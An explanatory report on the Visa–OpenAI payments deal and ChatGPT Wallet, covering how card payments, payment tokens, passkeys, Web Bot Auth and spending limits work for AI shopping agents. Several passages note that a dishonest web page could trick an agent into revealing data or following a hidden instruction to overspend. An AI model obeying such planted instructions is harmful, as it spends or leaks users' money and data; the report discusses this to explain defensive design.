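# Visa Payments in ChatGPT and Purchases by AI Agents

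## The deal in brief, and how a card payment works

On June 10, 2026, at the Visa Payments Forum in San Francisco, the card network Visa and the AI company OpenAI announced a plan to build Visa's payment network into OpenAI's products so that AI agents in ChatGPT could buy things for users. An agent is software that can take actions for a user as well as answer questions. Visa's press release (Visa, 2026) described the plan in the future tense. The product available now is ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with Visa and two of Visa's rivals, Mastercard and American Express. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, and the user must approve every purchase. Agents that buy without asking each time are still only planned. At launch, only US subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan could use the wallet. On December 4, Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT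 Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reported that OpenAI and American Express had begun to add US subscribers to another paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, if they hold American Express cards.

OpenAI designed the wallet to work with shops' existing payment systems, so an agent's purchase mostly follows the same route as any other online card purchase.

### An ordinary purchase

Suppose a customer buying $100 headphones online enters a Visa credit card number and clicks "buy." The bank that gave the customer the card, called the issuer, lends the customer the $100. The merchant has an account at its own bank, called the acquiring bank. Visa acts only as the card network, which carries payment messages between the two banks and sets the rules for them.

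The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes what happens next. The shop's payment page collects the card details and passes them to a processor, a company that handles payment data for merchants. The processor forwards them to the merchant's bank and on to Visa. The card number shows where the message has to go, since Visa numbers generally begin with 4 and the first six to eight digits identify the issuer. The issuer checks that the customer's account has enough credit and shows no sign of fraud, then accepts or declines the payment in real time, a decision called authorization. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator notes that the issuer may ask for additional authentication before it decides. The answer goes back along the same chain, and if the payment is accepted, the shop ships the headphones.

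The issuer makes this decision with little information. It knows its customer's account and payment history, and the request gives it the amount, the merchant and a code for the merchant's line of business, but ordinarily no list of what is in the cart. The merchant knows which headphones it sold and where to send them, but almost nothing about the person who typed the card number. Visa can sell fraud monitoring because it sees the messages that pass between the banks for this payment and a vast number of others. All three have to infer what the customer actually wanted.

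Authorization moves no money. Clearing comes next, when the network and the banks exchange the details of the payment, followed by settlement, when the issuer sends the funds to the merchant's bank. Clearing and settlement together usually take one to three business days. The merchant often has its money sooner because its bank credits the account once the issuer approves the payment, making the merchant a small loan until the issuer pays. The customer pays the issuer at the end of the billing cycle or carries the balance and owes interest on it.

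The merchant pays a fee that is typically 1% to 3% of the sale. On a $100 sale with a 3% fee, it keeps $97 and the other parties divide $3. The largest share is interchange, which the merchant's bank pays the issuer for handling the transaction and for taking the risk that the customer never pays the bill. Visa sets the interchange fee but does not receive it. A card network needs banks to issue its cards, and a higher interchange fee makes the network more attractive to them.

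The Congressional Research Service reproduced Visa's rates from October 2023. For the largest retailers, they were $1.53 on a $100 purchase with a basic credit card and as much as $2.40 with a Visa Infinite card. Rates are slightly higher online than in stores because the risk of fraud is higher. Visa's own fee is far smaller, around 10 to 20 cents on $100. Of a $3 fee, roughly $2 goes to the issuer, and the processor and the merchant's bank share what is left after Visa's fee. Visa does well because it collects its small fee on so many payments.

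If the headphones never arrive and the merchant ignores the customer's emails, the customer can complain to the issuer, which can investigate and decide for either side. If the issuer finds the merchant at fault, it takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and that bank charges the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback. Customers also use chargebacks to contest payments they say they never made. If a merchant's bank expects many chargebacks, it holds part of the merchant's money in reserve until the time for disputes has passed.

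American Express, one of the three networks behind ChatGPT Wallet, also acts as the issuer and the merchant's bank, so it carries the message, makes the authorization decision and pays the merchant itself. Visa and Mastercard, by contrast, have to get thousands of separate banks to take part.

### What an AI agent does

A chatbot answers a question about headphones, while an AI agent can also open the shop's website, put the headphones in the cart, fill in the address and pay. Both can run on the same AI model. They differ in what the software can do, and the ability that matters here is spending someone's money.

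At the June event, Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the standard example, in which a customer tells ChatGPT to look for wireless headphones under $150 and the chatbot finds a pair and buys it. The Associated Press article *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) recounted it the next day. The example leaves out an important detail, whether ChatGPT asks before it pays. An agent can give three levels of help with a purchase, and much of the confusion about the Visa deal comes from treating them as the same.

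At the lowest level, the agent compares products and recommends one, and the customer goes to the shop and pays in the usual way. This is already common. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion and reports that many of them use it to research products and decide what to buy. Forestell thinks most people are comfortable with this, but he told the Associated Press that letting the agent do the buying "just requires a whole different level of trust."

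At the next level, the agent buys after approval. It fills the cart and completes the checkout only if the user approves what is in it. ChatGPT Wallet works like this today. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card that will be charged, and confirms with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its earlier way to buy inside ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported that users also had to agree explicitly to each step, and guessed that they might one day let the software buy without checking with them first.

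That further step is delegation, in which the user sets limits in advance and the agent buys within them without anyone reviewing each order. A parent might tell an agent to keep the house stocked with diapers and never to spend more than $80 a month on them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the limits OpenAI has in mind are a maximum amount, a category of purchase or a period of time. OpenAI expects people to delegate eventually but has not launched the feature.

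Forestell expects people to get used to letting agents buy without asking. He told Ortutay and Sweet that most purchases will at first still involve a notification and the user's approval, but after a thousand of those, the agent may ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" This is a plausible account of how people come to trust a tool, but it also means that many users may delegate purchases just when they have stopped reading what they approve.

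### When software presses "buy"

In an ordinary online purchase, the customer's click starts the payment and is evidence that the customer wanted this item at this price. The evidence is imperfect because a thief with a stolen card number can also click, which is part of why online payments carry higher fees. But once the bank and the merchant are satisfied that the cardholder was at the keyboard, they can more or less assume that the cardholder saw the product and the price and chose to buy.

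Card disputes depend on this inference. Forestell said in June that Visa will keep asking the same basic questions about agents' purchases as about any others: whether the customer intended to buy, and whether the merchant handled the sale correctly.

When an agent clicks the buy button, the click shows only that software reached the end of a checkout page. The customer expressed their intent earlier, in an instruction typed into ChatGPT that neither the merchant nor the issuer saw. The agent interpreted that instruction, chose a shop and picked a product before it clicked.

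In Forestell's headphones example, the agent could order a $140 pair made for children. The card is genuine, the cardholder did ask for wireless headphones, the price is under the limit, and the merchant shipped what was ordered. The issuer would see nothing wrong with the authorization request, and in a later dispute the answer to both of Visa's questions could be close to yes, even though the customer has the wrong headphones. Forestell acknowledged such cases, in which customer and merchant both behave properly but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." He said Visa is responding by changing the data it collects and how it handles payment tokens, the substitute card numbers that agents use in place of real ones.

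Without the click as evidence, a legitimate purchase can also look like fraud. Many online shops try to keep automated buyers out of their checkouts. These shops now have to separate the bots they want from the bots they don't, as Pogorelec (2026) observes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. OpenAI warned at the launch that some websites may block agents by accident. Fraud systems may also mistake legitimate orders for bad ones, leading to declined payments and canceled orders, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*.

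How much evidence of the customer's consent the bank and the merchant lose depends on how much the agent does. If it only recommends products, they lose none, because the customer still clicks to buy. If the agent buys with the customer's approval, they keep much of that evidence, because the customer has looked at the items and the total, confirmed with a face or fingerprint scan, and left a record of what the agent was allowed to buy. But the customer now approves the purchase on OpenAI's screen instead of the merchant's page, so everyone else in the chain depends on OpenAI to ask clearly and record the answer accurately.

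Delegation is harder because the user approved a rule, perhaps weeks before the agent picked the product. A computer can easily check a rule such as "under $150," and an issuer could decline anything above that limit. But the user probably meant something closer to "the pair I would have picked," which no field in a payment message can record.

The companies, merchants, banks and customers disagree on four questions. Will many people let software spend their money, when so many are content to have it recommend things? Do spending limits and approvals prevent bad purchases, including ones that a dishonest website tricks an agent into making? When an agent buys the wrong thing, who bears the loss: the customer, the card issuer, the merchant or the company that built the agent? And who will make money from these purchases, given that several parties already share the fee on a card payment?

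## What was announced in June 2026 and what launched in November

The Visa deal was OpenAI's second attempt to turn ChatGPT into a place where people buy things. The first, Instant Checkout, had failed, and OpenAI shut it down three months before the deal. ChatGPT Wallet differs from Instant Checkout on several of the points that merchants had complained about.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025 with the payments company Stripe. The first sellers came from the online marketplace Etsy. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a purchase worked. When a user asked for a product, such as running shoes under $100, ChatGPT listed options from across the web. If a product's seller had joined the program, the user could tap "Buy," confirm the order, shipping address and card, and pay without leaving the chat. ChatGPT then sent the order to the seller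 in a standard format called the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI had developed with Stripe and published for anyone to use. The seller could accept or decline the order. If it accepted, it charged the customer through its usual payment provider and shipped the product.

ChatGPT did less in this arrangement than an agent does with the wallet. The user pressed the button, and ChatGPT passed the details to the shop. It could buy only from shops that had joined. OpenAI tried to make joining easy. A shop that already used Stripe might need only a line of code, and other shops could keep their payment processor if they adopted part of the protocol or a Stripe tool.

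At launch, anyone in the US with a ChatGPT account could use the feature, including on the free plan. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. OpenAI wrote that over a million merchants on Shopify, a company that runs online stores for other businesses, were "coming soon." At first, users could buy only one item at a time.

Merchants paid OpenAI what it called a "small fee" for each completed sale. OpenAI did not give the figure in its launch post. Ortutay and Sweet later put it at 4% of the purchase, which merchants considered too expensive. Merchants still had to process the payments themselves, so the 4% came on top of the usual cost of accepting a card. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price,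 quality and availability.

Few merchants signed up, although OpenAI had told its users to expect a million. On March 3, 2026, Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. That count included merchants selling through Google's tools as well as ChatGPT, so probably even fewer used Instant Checkout.

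The merchants that did take part sold little. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Etsy had made millions of items available, but a spokesperson said the feature never produced a large volume of sales. Daniel Danker, an executive vice president at Walmart, called Walmart's results disappointing. Shoppers were three times less likely to buy products sold inside the chatbot than those that required a click through to Walmart's website. The two groups contained different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap. Danker's explanation is still believable. He said customers worried that buying items one at a time would bring them five boxes instead of one, and many already had other items in a Walmart cart.

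Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal of Instant Checkout to March 4. OpenAI explained in a March 24 blog post that the initial version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide." In a longer extract quoted by The Keyword, OpenAI said merchants would now use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

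Retailers were more specific than "flexibility." In October 2025, a senior executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature lacked live stock levels, coupons, promotions, customer data, a link to the store's loyalty program and in-store pickup. Without live stock levels, ChatGPT can offer a product that has already sold out, which may account for some of the errors that Ortutay and Sweet mentioned without describing. Retailers also did not want ChatGPT to come between them and their customers. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, put the retailer's objection this way: "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base?" Shops make money by showing customers other things they might like, and they lose that chance if the sale happens elsewhere.

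The Associated Press blamed the fee for the low uptake among merchants. The fee can only be part of the explanation, because shoppers did not pay it and most of them still did not buy through ChatGPT. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed people using ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them.

The episode undermines the idea that the enormous audience researching products in ChatGPT will start buying there as soon as someone adds a buy button. It doesn't show that people refuse to buy things through an AI. Instant Checkout was a poor shop that allowed only one item per order and took no coupons, and customers might have avoided it on any website.

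After March, OpenAI steered retailers toward building their own apps inside ChatGPT. These apps can take payments, but Forrester found that most merchants with apps seemed to send customers to their own websites to pay. Instacart and Lowe's did so. Walmart's app let customers link their accounts and pay through Walmart. By the spring of 2026, then, ChatGPT was mostly back to recommending products and leaving retailers to handle the sale.

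### The PayPal agreement

OpenAI was also working with PayPal, which agreed in October 2025 to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT starting in 2026. According to Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT*, users would be able to pay from a bank account, a PayPal balance or a card, and would get PayPal's buyer protection and help with disputes. Merchants that used PayPal would have their products listed in ChatGPT.

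PayPal and OpenAI designed their agreement around Instant Checkout, so when OpenAI retired that feature in March, the PayPal wallet lost the checkout it was supposed to plug into. An undated PayPal shopping guide tells customers that they can buy inside AI chats such as Perplexity "and, soon, ChatGPT," but PayPal is not one of the partners OpenAI named when it launched ChatGPT Wallet. The agreement may still be in force, but there is no good evidence that it has led to a working product.

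### What Visa and OpenAI announced in June

Visa's press release of June 10 was more cautious than much of what people wrote about it. Visa announced a "strategic collaboration" and stated that its payment capabilities "will be integrated into OpenAI experiences." It did not mention ChatGPT. The only OpenAI product it named was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a sentence about business uses that the two companies would "explore." The connection to ChatGPT came from the event in San Francisco, where Visa's Forestell gave his headphones example.

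The companies said OpenAI would supply the agents that choose products and start purchases, while Visa would supply the network, the payment tokens and the fraud monitoring. Visa would also handle chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*.

Visa wrote that agents' purchases would take place within permissions and controls "such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals." This wording presents approval as one possible control and does not commit Visa to requiring it. A system that let an agent spend up to $200 a month at grocery stores without ever asking the user would fit the description.

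Journalists described the controls in slightly different ways. Axios reported that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, which suggests that each user would decide whether the agent had to ask. Agents would "eventually" be able to buy without the user checking out each time. Ortutay and Sweet listed required approval steps among the safeguards, and referred to approved merchants where Visa had written "merchant categories." A list of approved merchants could be limited to three that the user already trusts, whereas a category such as grocery stores would include thousands of shops the user has never heard of.

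A bigger discrepancy concerned whether any of this existed yet. Ortutay and Sweet reported Visa as saying that it "has embedded its payment network inside of ChatGPT," giving the chatbot the power to shop and pay independently. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the feature was already available. Further down, however, they wrote that the collaboration "will allow" users to link their Visa cards. Visa's own wording was a little unclear too. In an article published on the day of the announcement, Visa (2026) wrote that it "is bringing" its network to OpenAI's products.

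Other reports show that nobody could use the feature in June, though Visa may have connected some of its systems to OpenAI's by then. Axios reported that the two companies did not yet know exactly what the feature would look like for users. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* noted that there was no launch date, price or product. EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* described true agentic commerce (shopping in which an agent does some or all of the choosing and buying) as "largely unavailable to consumers."

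The companies left out most of the practical details:

- **Money.** They did not disclose the financial terms of the deal or what fees merchants and customers would pay.
- **Timing.** They gave no launch date, and the press release did not name the countries where the service would start.
- **Interface.** The nearest thing to a description came from Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, who told Axios that it might feel similar to Apple Pay or Shop Pay, services that store a customer's card so that they can pay with a tap or a click.

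The business uses were even less definite. Axios reported that the same setup could eventually let companies pay invoices and let Codex agents buy computing power or access to other companies' software while they worked. Birwadker also said that other platforms could use the integration over time, so Visa does not seem to have promised OpenAI exclusivity.

The plan's reach was new. Instant Checkout could sell only the products of merchants that had joined, and earlier efforts by others were similarly limited. Amazon's Alexa, for instance, could shop only on Amazon. Visa already has agreements that let its cards work at more than 175 million merchant locations. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI's agents would be able to pay at any of these "in principle." The qualification is needed because many of those locations must be physical shops, which a software agent cannot visit, and an online shop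 that accepts Visa cards can still turn away a bot. Even so, OpenAI would no longer have to recruit merchants one by one. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) described the deal as "another path into commerce" for OpenAI, alongside the protocol it had built with Stripe.

### What launched in November

ChatGPT Wallet launched five months later, on November 13, with American Express and Mastercard as partners alongside Visa. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, presented it as OpenAI's renewed push into shopping after Instant Checkout.

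At launch, a user had to be at least 18, live in the US and subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported that the wallet accepts Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards issued in the US. OpenAI specified "eligible" cards, so the wallet may not accept every card from these networks. Dots were the only agents that could shop with the wallet at launch, although OpenAI's short description of it also mentions agents in Codex and in another product, ChatGPT Work.

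Pro subscribers are a small share of ChatGPT's users. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September. That is about one in twelve of its weekly users, and only some of the paying users subscribe to Pro.

The companies said they were deliberately starting small. OpenAI wants to learn from real purchases and make the wallet more reliable before more people use it. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's product work on payments, told CNBC that the industry would need time to build the right infrastructure. Luke Gebb, the head of innovation at American Express, said it made sense to "start it in a contained environment" and expand from there. He added that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" whenever it chose because so many people use ChatGPT.

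The only expansion reported since then came in December, when access opened to Plus subscribers with American Express cards. Visa had made the June announcement, but a competitor's cardholders were the first to get wider access. One reason may be that American Express issues its own cards, so it can decide for its cardholders without waiting for other banks.

The wallet is open to far fewer users than Instant Checkout, but potentially to many more shops. Merchants do not have to join a program, because the agent pays with what looks to them like an ordinary card number. They also keep control of their prices, returns and customer service. As Constantin noted, OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now, so there is currently no 4% fee.

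Merchants may still have to set up their sites to let OpenAI's agents through, and OpenAI published a guide, the Commerce Partner Playbook, that explains how. One of its recommendations, according to Pogorelec, is that shops set up their firewalls to recognize Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot sign its requests so that a website can verify where they come from. Some merchants, such as Amazon, deliberately reject agents, and United Airlines announced its own policy two days before the wallet launched.

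### Is this the product that Visa promised?

The wallet is probably the first result of the June deal, but the launch reports by Newsroom America, Steele and Inquisitr do not mention the June announcement. Newsroom America quotes executives from Mastercard and American Express but nobody from Visa.

The November launch fits the June announcement well, which is the evidence that the two are connected. In June, Visa promised to supply payment tokens for purchases by OpenAI's agents, and in November the card networks began to do this. Gebb called the wallet the first integration of American Express's own program for agent payments, Agentic Commerce Experiences. Visa Intelligent Commerce, the program under which Visa announced the OpenAI deal, presumably serves the same purpose when a user pays with a Visa card.

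If so, OpenAI has carried out only part of the June plan, and in a form that readers of Visa's press release would not have expected. Visa is one of three networks in the wallet. Every purchase now requires approval, which Visa had listed as one option among several. The spending limits and merchant restrictions have not appeared.

Launching in this order makes practical sense because users who check every purchase themselves have less need for a spending limit. Limits become essential once the agent can buy without asking, and OpenAI plans to introduce them together with delegation, though it has given no date.

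The limits OpenAI plans differ slightly but significantly from Visa's. Visa wrote of merchant categories, which restrict where an agent can shop, while OpenAI, in the statement that Steele quoted, wrote of "purchase categories," which restrict what it can buy. An issuer could enforce a rule such as "only at pharmacies" with the information it already gets, but enforcing "only medicine" would require someone to check the items in the cart.

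The table compares the June announcement with the position in early December 2026.

| | Promised in June | Working now | Planned, with no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Merchants covered** | In principle, any merchant that accepts Visa | Online shops that accept the user's card and do not block the agent | Wider access, through work with businesses and banks |
| **Spending limits** | Named as a possible control | None announced; the user sees the total before each purchase | A maximum set by the user, as part of delegation |
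| **Merchant restrictions** | Named as a possible control, by category of merchant | None announced | Limits by category of purchase |
| **Approval** | Named as a possible control | Required for every purchase | Approval in advance, within limits the user sets |
| **Business uses** | To be explored, including purchases by Codex agents and invoice payments | None announced; the wallet works only in dots | Use by agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex |

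## How an agent's purchase is paid for and limited, step by step

OpenAI has described what a user sees when buying something with ChatGPT Wallet. Much of the processing happens at the card network, out of the user's sight, and Visa's developer documentation is the best guide to that part. Visa wrote it for any company that builds shopping agents, so it shows how the wallet probably handles a Visa card but leaves some details unsettled. American Express and Mastercard run their own systems, which may differ.

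### Buying the headphones

Suppose a ChatGPT Pro subscriber with a Visa card wants the item in Forestell's example, a pair of wireless headphones for less than $150.

The user first adds the card to the wallet, which they need to do only once. In Visa's system, the issuer then checks that the person adding the card is the cardholder. Without that check, a thief could add a stolen card number to their own wallet and have an agent shop with it.

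Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), which is for businesses that put AI agents on their own websites, describes the procedure. The issuer can accept the customer's device immediately or ask for more proof, such as a one-time code sent by text message, a confirmation in the bank's app or a phone call. The device then creates a passkey, a secret key that stays on the phone or computer and works only when the owner unlocks it with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. With the passkey, the customer doesn't have to repeat the issuer's checks for every purchase. Each passkey covers one card on one device.

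The process looks fairly ordinary to the customer. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, Basis Theory's documentation for a similar service, describes screens where the customer chooses a way to verify, enters the code, creates the passkey, and then approves the purchase.

The wallet has to handle the real card number at this stage, and Visa and the issuer already have it. But OpenAI says the wallet never shares the number with the agent or the shop. Keeping the number from the agent makes sense because the agent reads web pages, and a dishonest page might trick it into revealing any information it has. It is unclear whether OpenAI keeps the number afterwards or only a substitute for it.

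Next, the user asks for the headphones. The agent searches, chooses a $129 pair and adds it to the cart on a shop's website. Tax and delivery bring the total to $144. So far, the agent has seen the user's request and the shop's pages. The shop has seen a visitor filling a cart, and the issuer has not received any information about the purchase.

Visa might already be involved at this point. In its overview for developers, Visa offers agents "personalization signals" drawn from a cardholder's past purchases, if the cardholder consents. In Visa's invented example, a customer asks for new shoes and notices that her agent now needs less back and forth to identify her taste. The launch reports on ChatGPT Wallet do not mention any such feature.

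The wallet then shows the user the headphones, the $144 total and the card, and the user approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. OpenAI has a record of the approval, but it is less clear how much of that record anyone else receives. For a passkey check, Visa requires the total, the currency, the merchant's name and web address, and details of the device such as its screen height. It does not require a list of items, so Visa could know that the cardholder approved $144 at this shop but not that it was for headphones.

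It is also unclear whether the wallet's Face ID check uses a Visa passkey. If it does, Visa can verify the check directly. If OpenAI runs the check separately, Visa has to trust OpenAI's report that the user passed.

The card network supplies a payment token only after the user approves, according to Newsroom America. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. This order provides some protection, because an agent that acts before the approval has nothing to pay with. In Visa's version, the agent's request for payment details includes the amount and the merchant, and Visa compares the request with the user's instruction before replying.

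The agent types the token into the shop's payment form, as a person would type a card number. The shop now has the order, the delivery address and a token that looks like a card number. Its payment request reaches Visa by the usual route. Visa recognizes the number as a token, checks that the request matches the payment the agent described, and looks up the real card.

The issuer accepts or declines the payment based on the same information it has about any other online purchase, though it may also learn that an agent made this one. Visa's current developer instructions require an intermediary that registers an agent company with Visa to set the company's type to "AI_AGENT," so Visa has that information to pass on. This doesn't mean issuers receive or use it.

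If the issuer accepts, the $144 appears on the user's real card, with the usual rewards, and the shop ships the headphones. Visa tells the agent's operator the outcome. It also collects "commerce signals" from the agent, which are meant to help trace a purchase if the customer later disputes it.

### What a payment token does

The card network keeps a list that matches each payment token to a real card number. A Visa token has the same number of digits as a Visa card number and also starts with a 4, so a shop's payment form accepts it and the shop's bank sends it to Visa without needing to know that it is a substitute. Visa finds the matching card number and forwards the request to the card's issuer. Refunds take the same route in reverse, so the network has to keep the match on record after the purchase.

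Phone wallets such as Apple Pay have used tokens for years, but giving them to AI agents for specific uses is new. In June, Visa wrote that purchases by OpenAI's agents would use tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases."

When a token is bound to an agent, only one company can use the token to get payment details from Visa. Visa gives each company that requests tokens an identifier, the token requestor ID. A company that connects to Visa's system must also register its agent and the key its agent uses to sign messages. When the company asks for the details it needs to pay a shop, Visa first checks the agent's signature. Another company's agent could not get the details with the same token, because it could not produce the signature.

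"Agent" here seems to mean a company's product, not the individual dot a user is talking to. A company with what Visa calls a "single branded agent" can hold the identifier itself or connect through an intermediary that holds one identifier and tells Visa which company each request comes from. Both arrangements let Visa distinguish one company's agents from another's, but it would be up to OpenAI to distinguish a user's trustworthy dot from the same user's confused one.

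Binding the token to an agent also stops helping once the agent has typed the number into a form, because neither the shop nor Visa can tell from the digits who typed them. From then on, the protection comes from binding the token to a use, which for the headphones means $144 at one shop.

A thief who has a real card number, its expiry date and its security code can try to buy from any online shop until the issuer cancels the card. The customer then needs a new card and has to update the number everywhere they had saved it. If Visa's checks work as it describes, a thief could use the headphones token only at one shop and for one amount. The thief could try to use it before the agent does, or try to buy something else from that shop for exactly $144, but would gain little either way. Visa can also cancel a token without affecting the card.

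How much this protects users of ChatGPT Wallet depends on whether each token works only once. OpenAI describes a token that the network supplies after an approval, but Visa's system creates a lasting token when the user enrolls the card, and the agent then collects separate payment details for each purchase. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI uses "token" to mean the details of a single purchase. It is unclear whether the user gets a new card number each time or the same substitute number with a new security code. It is also unclear whether American Express and Mastercard limit their tokens to one shop and one amount, as Visa describes.

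OpenAI's earlier *Delegated Payment Spec* used a different kind of token. The card details went to the merchant's payment processor, which returned a token for a single payment within set limits. OpenAI passed this token to the merchant at checkout. The limits were tight, but the merchant's processor had to support the system, whereas the wallet's tokens work with merchants' existing payment forms.

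A token protects the card number and limits what a thief can do if the token is stolen, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgment. If the agent picks a bad shop and the user approves the purchase, Visa will still supply a valid token for that shop.

### How a shop can recognize an agent

An agent has to reach the payment form before it can pay, so a shop that allows OpenAI's agents needs a way to tell them apart from the bots it blocks.

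Websites have traditionally identified a visitor's software by the name it gives itself and the internet address it connects from. Lohe and Allen, who work with Cloudflare, point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that bots can fake both. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, has proposed Web Bot Auth as a more reliable method.

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The agent's operator keeps one key private and publishes the other. Whenever the agent asks a website for a page, it signs the request with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key, but they can't use the public key to forge a signature.

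The signature covers specific parts of the request, which in Lohe and Allen's example include the website's name and the page's address. The agent also states when it made the signature, when the signature expires (an hour later in the example), and which public key to use to check it. It adds a nonce, a random value that it should never use twice.

When the request arrives, Cloudflare confirms that it carries a signature, then fetches the public key from a directory unless it already has a copy. It checks that the signature hasn't expired and that the request doesn't reuse a recent nonce, which stops an attacker from copying a genuine request and sending it again. Cloudflare then reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it. If even one character of that text has changed, for example in the page's address, the test fails.

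Web Bot Auth lets a shop verify that a request comes from, say, OpenAI's agent. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) also requires agent companies to register with Visa, which lists the public keys of registered agents in its own directory. Each request carries a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and Cloudflare checks this label along with the signature. A shop could, for example, let agents view its catalog but block them at checkout.

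The agent can also use the protocol to tell the shop whom it is shopping for. If the customer consents, the agent can pass on an email address, a phone number or a loyalty number. It can also supply a payment account reference, a code that stands for the customer's card account but can't be used to pay. A shop that already has the card on file can use this code to recognize the customer. This could address one of the retailers' complaints about Instant Checkout, which did not connect with their loyalty programs and customer data.

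Passing on payment data is optional, as Visa explained when it launched the protocol in October 2025. The shop can tell the agent whether it wants to be paid through a network token, the ordinary guest checkout or a micropayment. The agent's signature is therefore separate from its payment. The issuer can still decline the payment after the shop has recognized the agent, and the shop's firewall may block an agent that has a valid token.

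Shops can check an agent's signature themselves. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes this as the merchant's main task and comes with sample code. Most shops would find it easier to let a company such as Cloudflare do it. Lohe and Allen wrote that Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, and that American Express would also build on Web Bot Auth.

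A valid signature shows that a registered agent recently sent this request to this page, with the stated purpose of browsing or paying, but the shop still can't see what the user asked for. If a user wants headphones for less than $150 and the agent tries to buy a $400 pair, the signature is just as valid. Visa therefore overstates what the signature shows by itself when it says a valid one proves that the agent is genuine and "has the user's permission to act." Lohe and Allen list the user's instructions among the things a merchant would want to know, but none of the three functions they then describe gives the merchant those instructions.

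ChatGPT Wallet appears to use the simpler method with shops. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI asks sites in its playbook to recognize Web Bot Auth, and does not mention Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. OpenAI's agents may still use that protocol to identify themselves to Visa, even when the shop never checks. Visa currently requires companies that connect directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce to join the protocol, because it uses the agent's signature when deciding whether to release payment details.

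### Where each limit takes effect

The simplest way to limit an agent's spending is to tell it the limit, as the user's request does with "under $150." A capable AI model will usually stay within the limit, but it might misread the words or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a web page. The limit is firmer if ordinary software outside the model compares the price with it and blocks the purchase when the price is too high.

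The wallet, the card network and the issuer could each run software like this, but only OpenAI's wallet has access to the cart, and Visa sees only payments made with Visa cards. The table shows how the three controls work in Visa's system and whether the wallet has them.

| | What Visa's system stores | When Visa can check it | In ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending limit** | A maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time | When the agent asks for payment details, and when the shop requests payment | Planned, as part of delegation |
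| **Merchant restriction** | The merchant for each payment; Visa has also announced limits by category | When the agent asks for payment details, and when the shop requests payment | Planned, but by category of purchase |
| **Approval** | The method, result and time of the user's security check | Before it releases payment details | Required for every purchase |

#### Spending limits

Visa requires each purchase instruction to include a spending limit, called a "decline threshold," with an amount and a currency. The instruction must also include a description and an expiry time. For the headphones, an agent might send Visa a threshold of 150 US dollars, the description "wireless headphones" and an expiry time at the end of the week.

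The amount is easy to enforce. Visa says the agent's request for payment details has to match the user's instruction, so an attempt to buy a $170 pair should fail. It also says the shop's request for payment has to match what the agent asked for, so an attempt to charge $244 for the $144 order should fail too.

In a real order, a shop might send two items separately and charge for each when it ships, or the final delivery cost might differ from the estimate. Visa's overview does not explain how large a difference its system allows, or whether Visa declines a mismatched payment itself or leaves the decision to the issuer. The description is harder to enforce than the amount, because the shop's payment request usually contains no list of items to compare it with.

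Visa's documents also differ on when the agent records the instruction. In *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a version of the developer documentation on Bank of America's site for merchants, the agent sends the instruction as soon as the customer makes the request. Visa can then hold the agent to "under $150" while it is still choosing. In Visa's overview, Julie chooses her shoes first, and the instruction records that choice. The limit is then close to the price of the shoes, so it can stop the shop from charging more but doesn't affect which shoes the agent suggests.

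ChatGPT Wallet looks more like Julie's purchase. The user approves a specific cart and total, and OpenAI has not announced any separate limit. If the agent puts a $160 pair in the cart, the user has to notice the price. That may be fine for headphones, because the user can decide the better pair is worth another $10.

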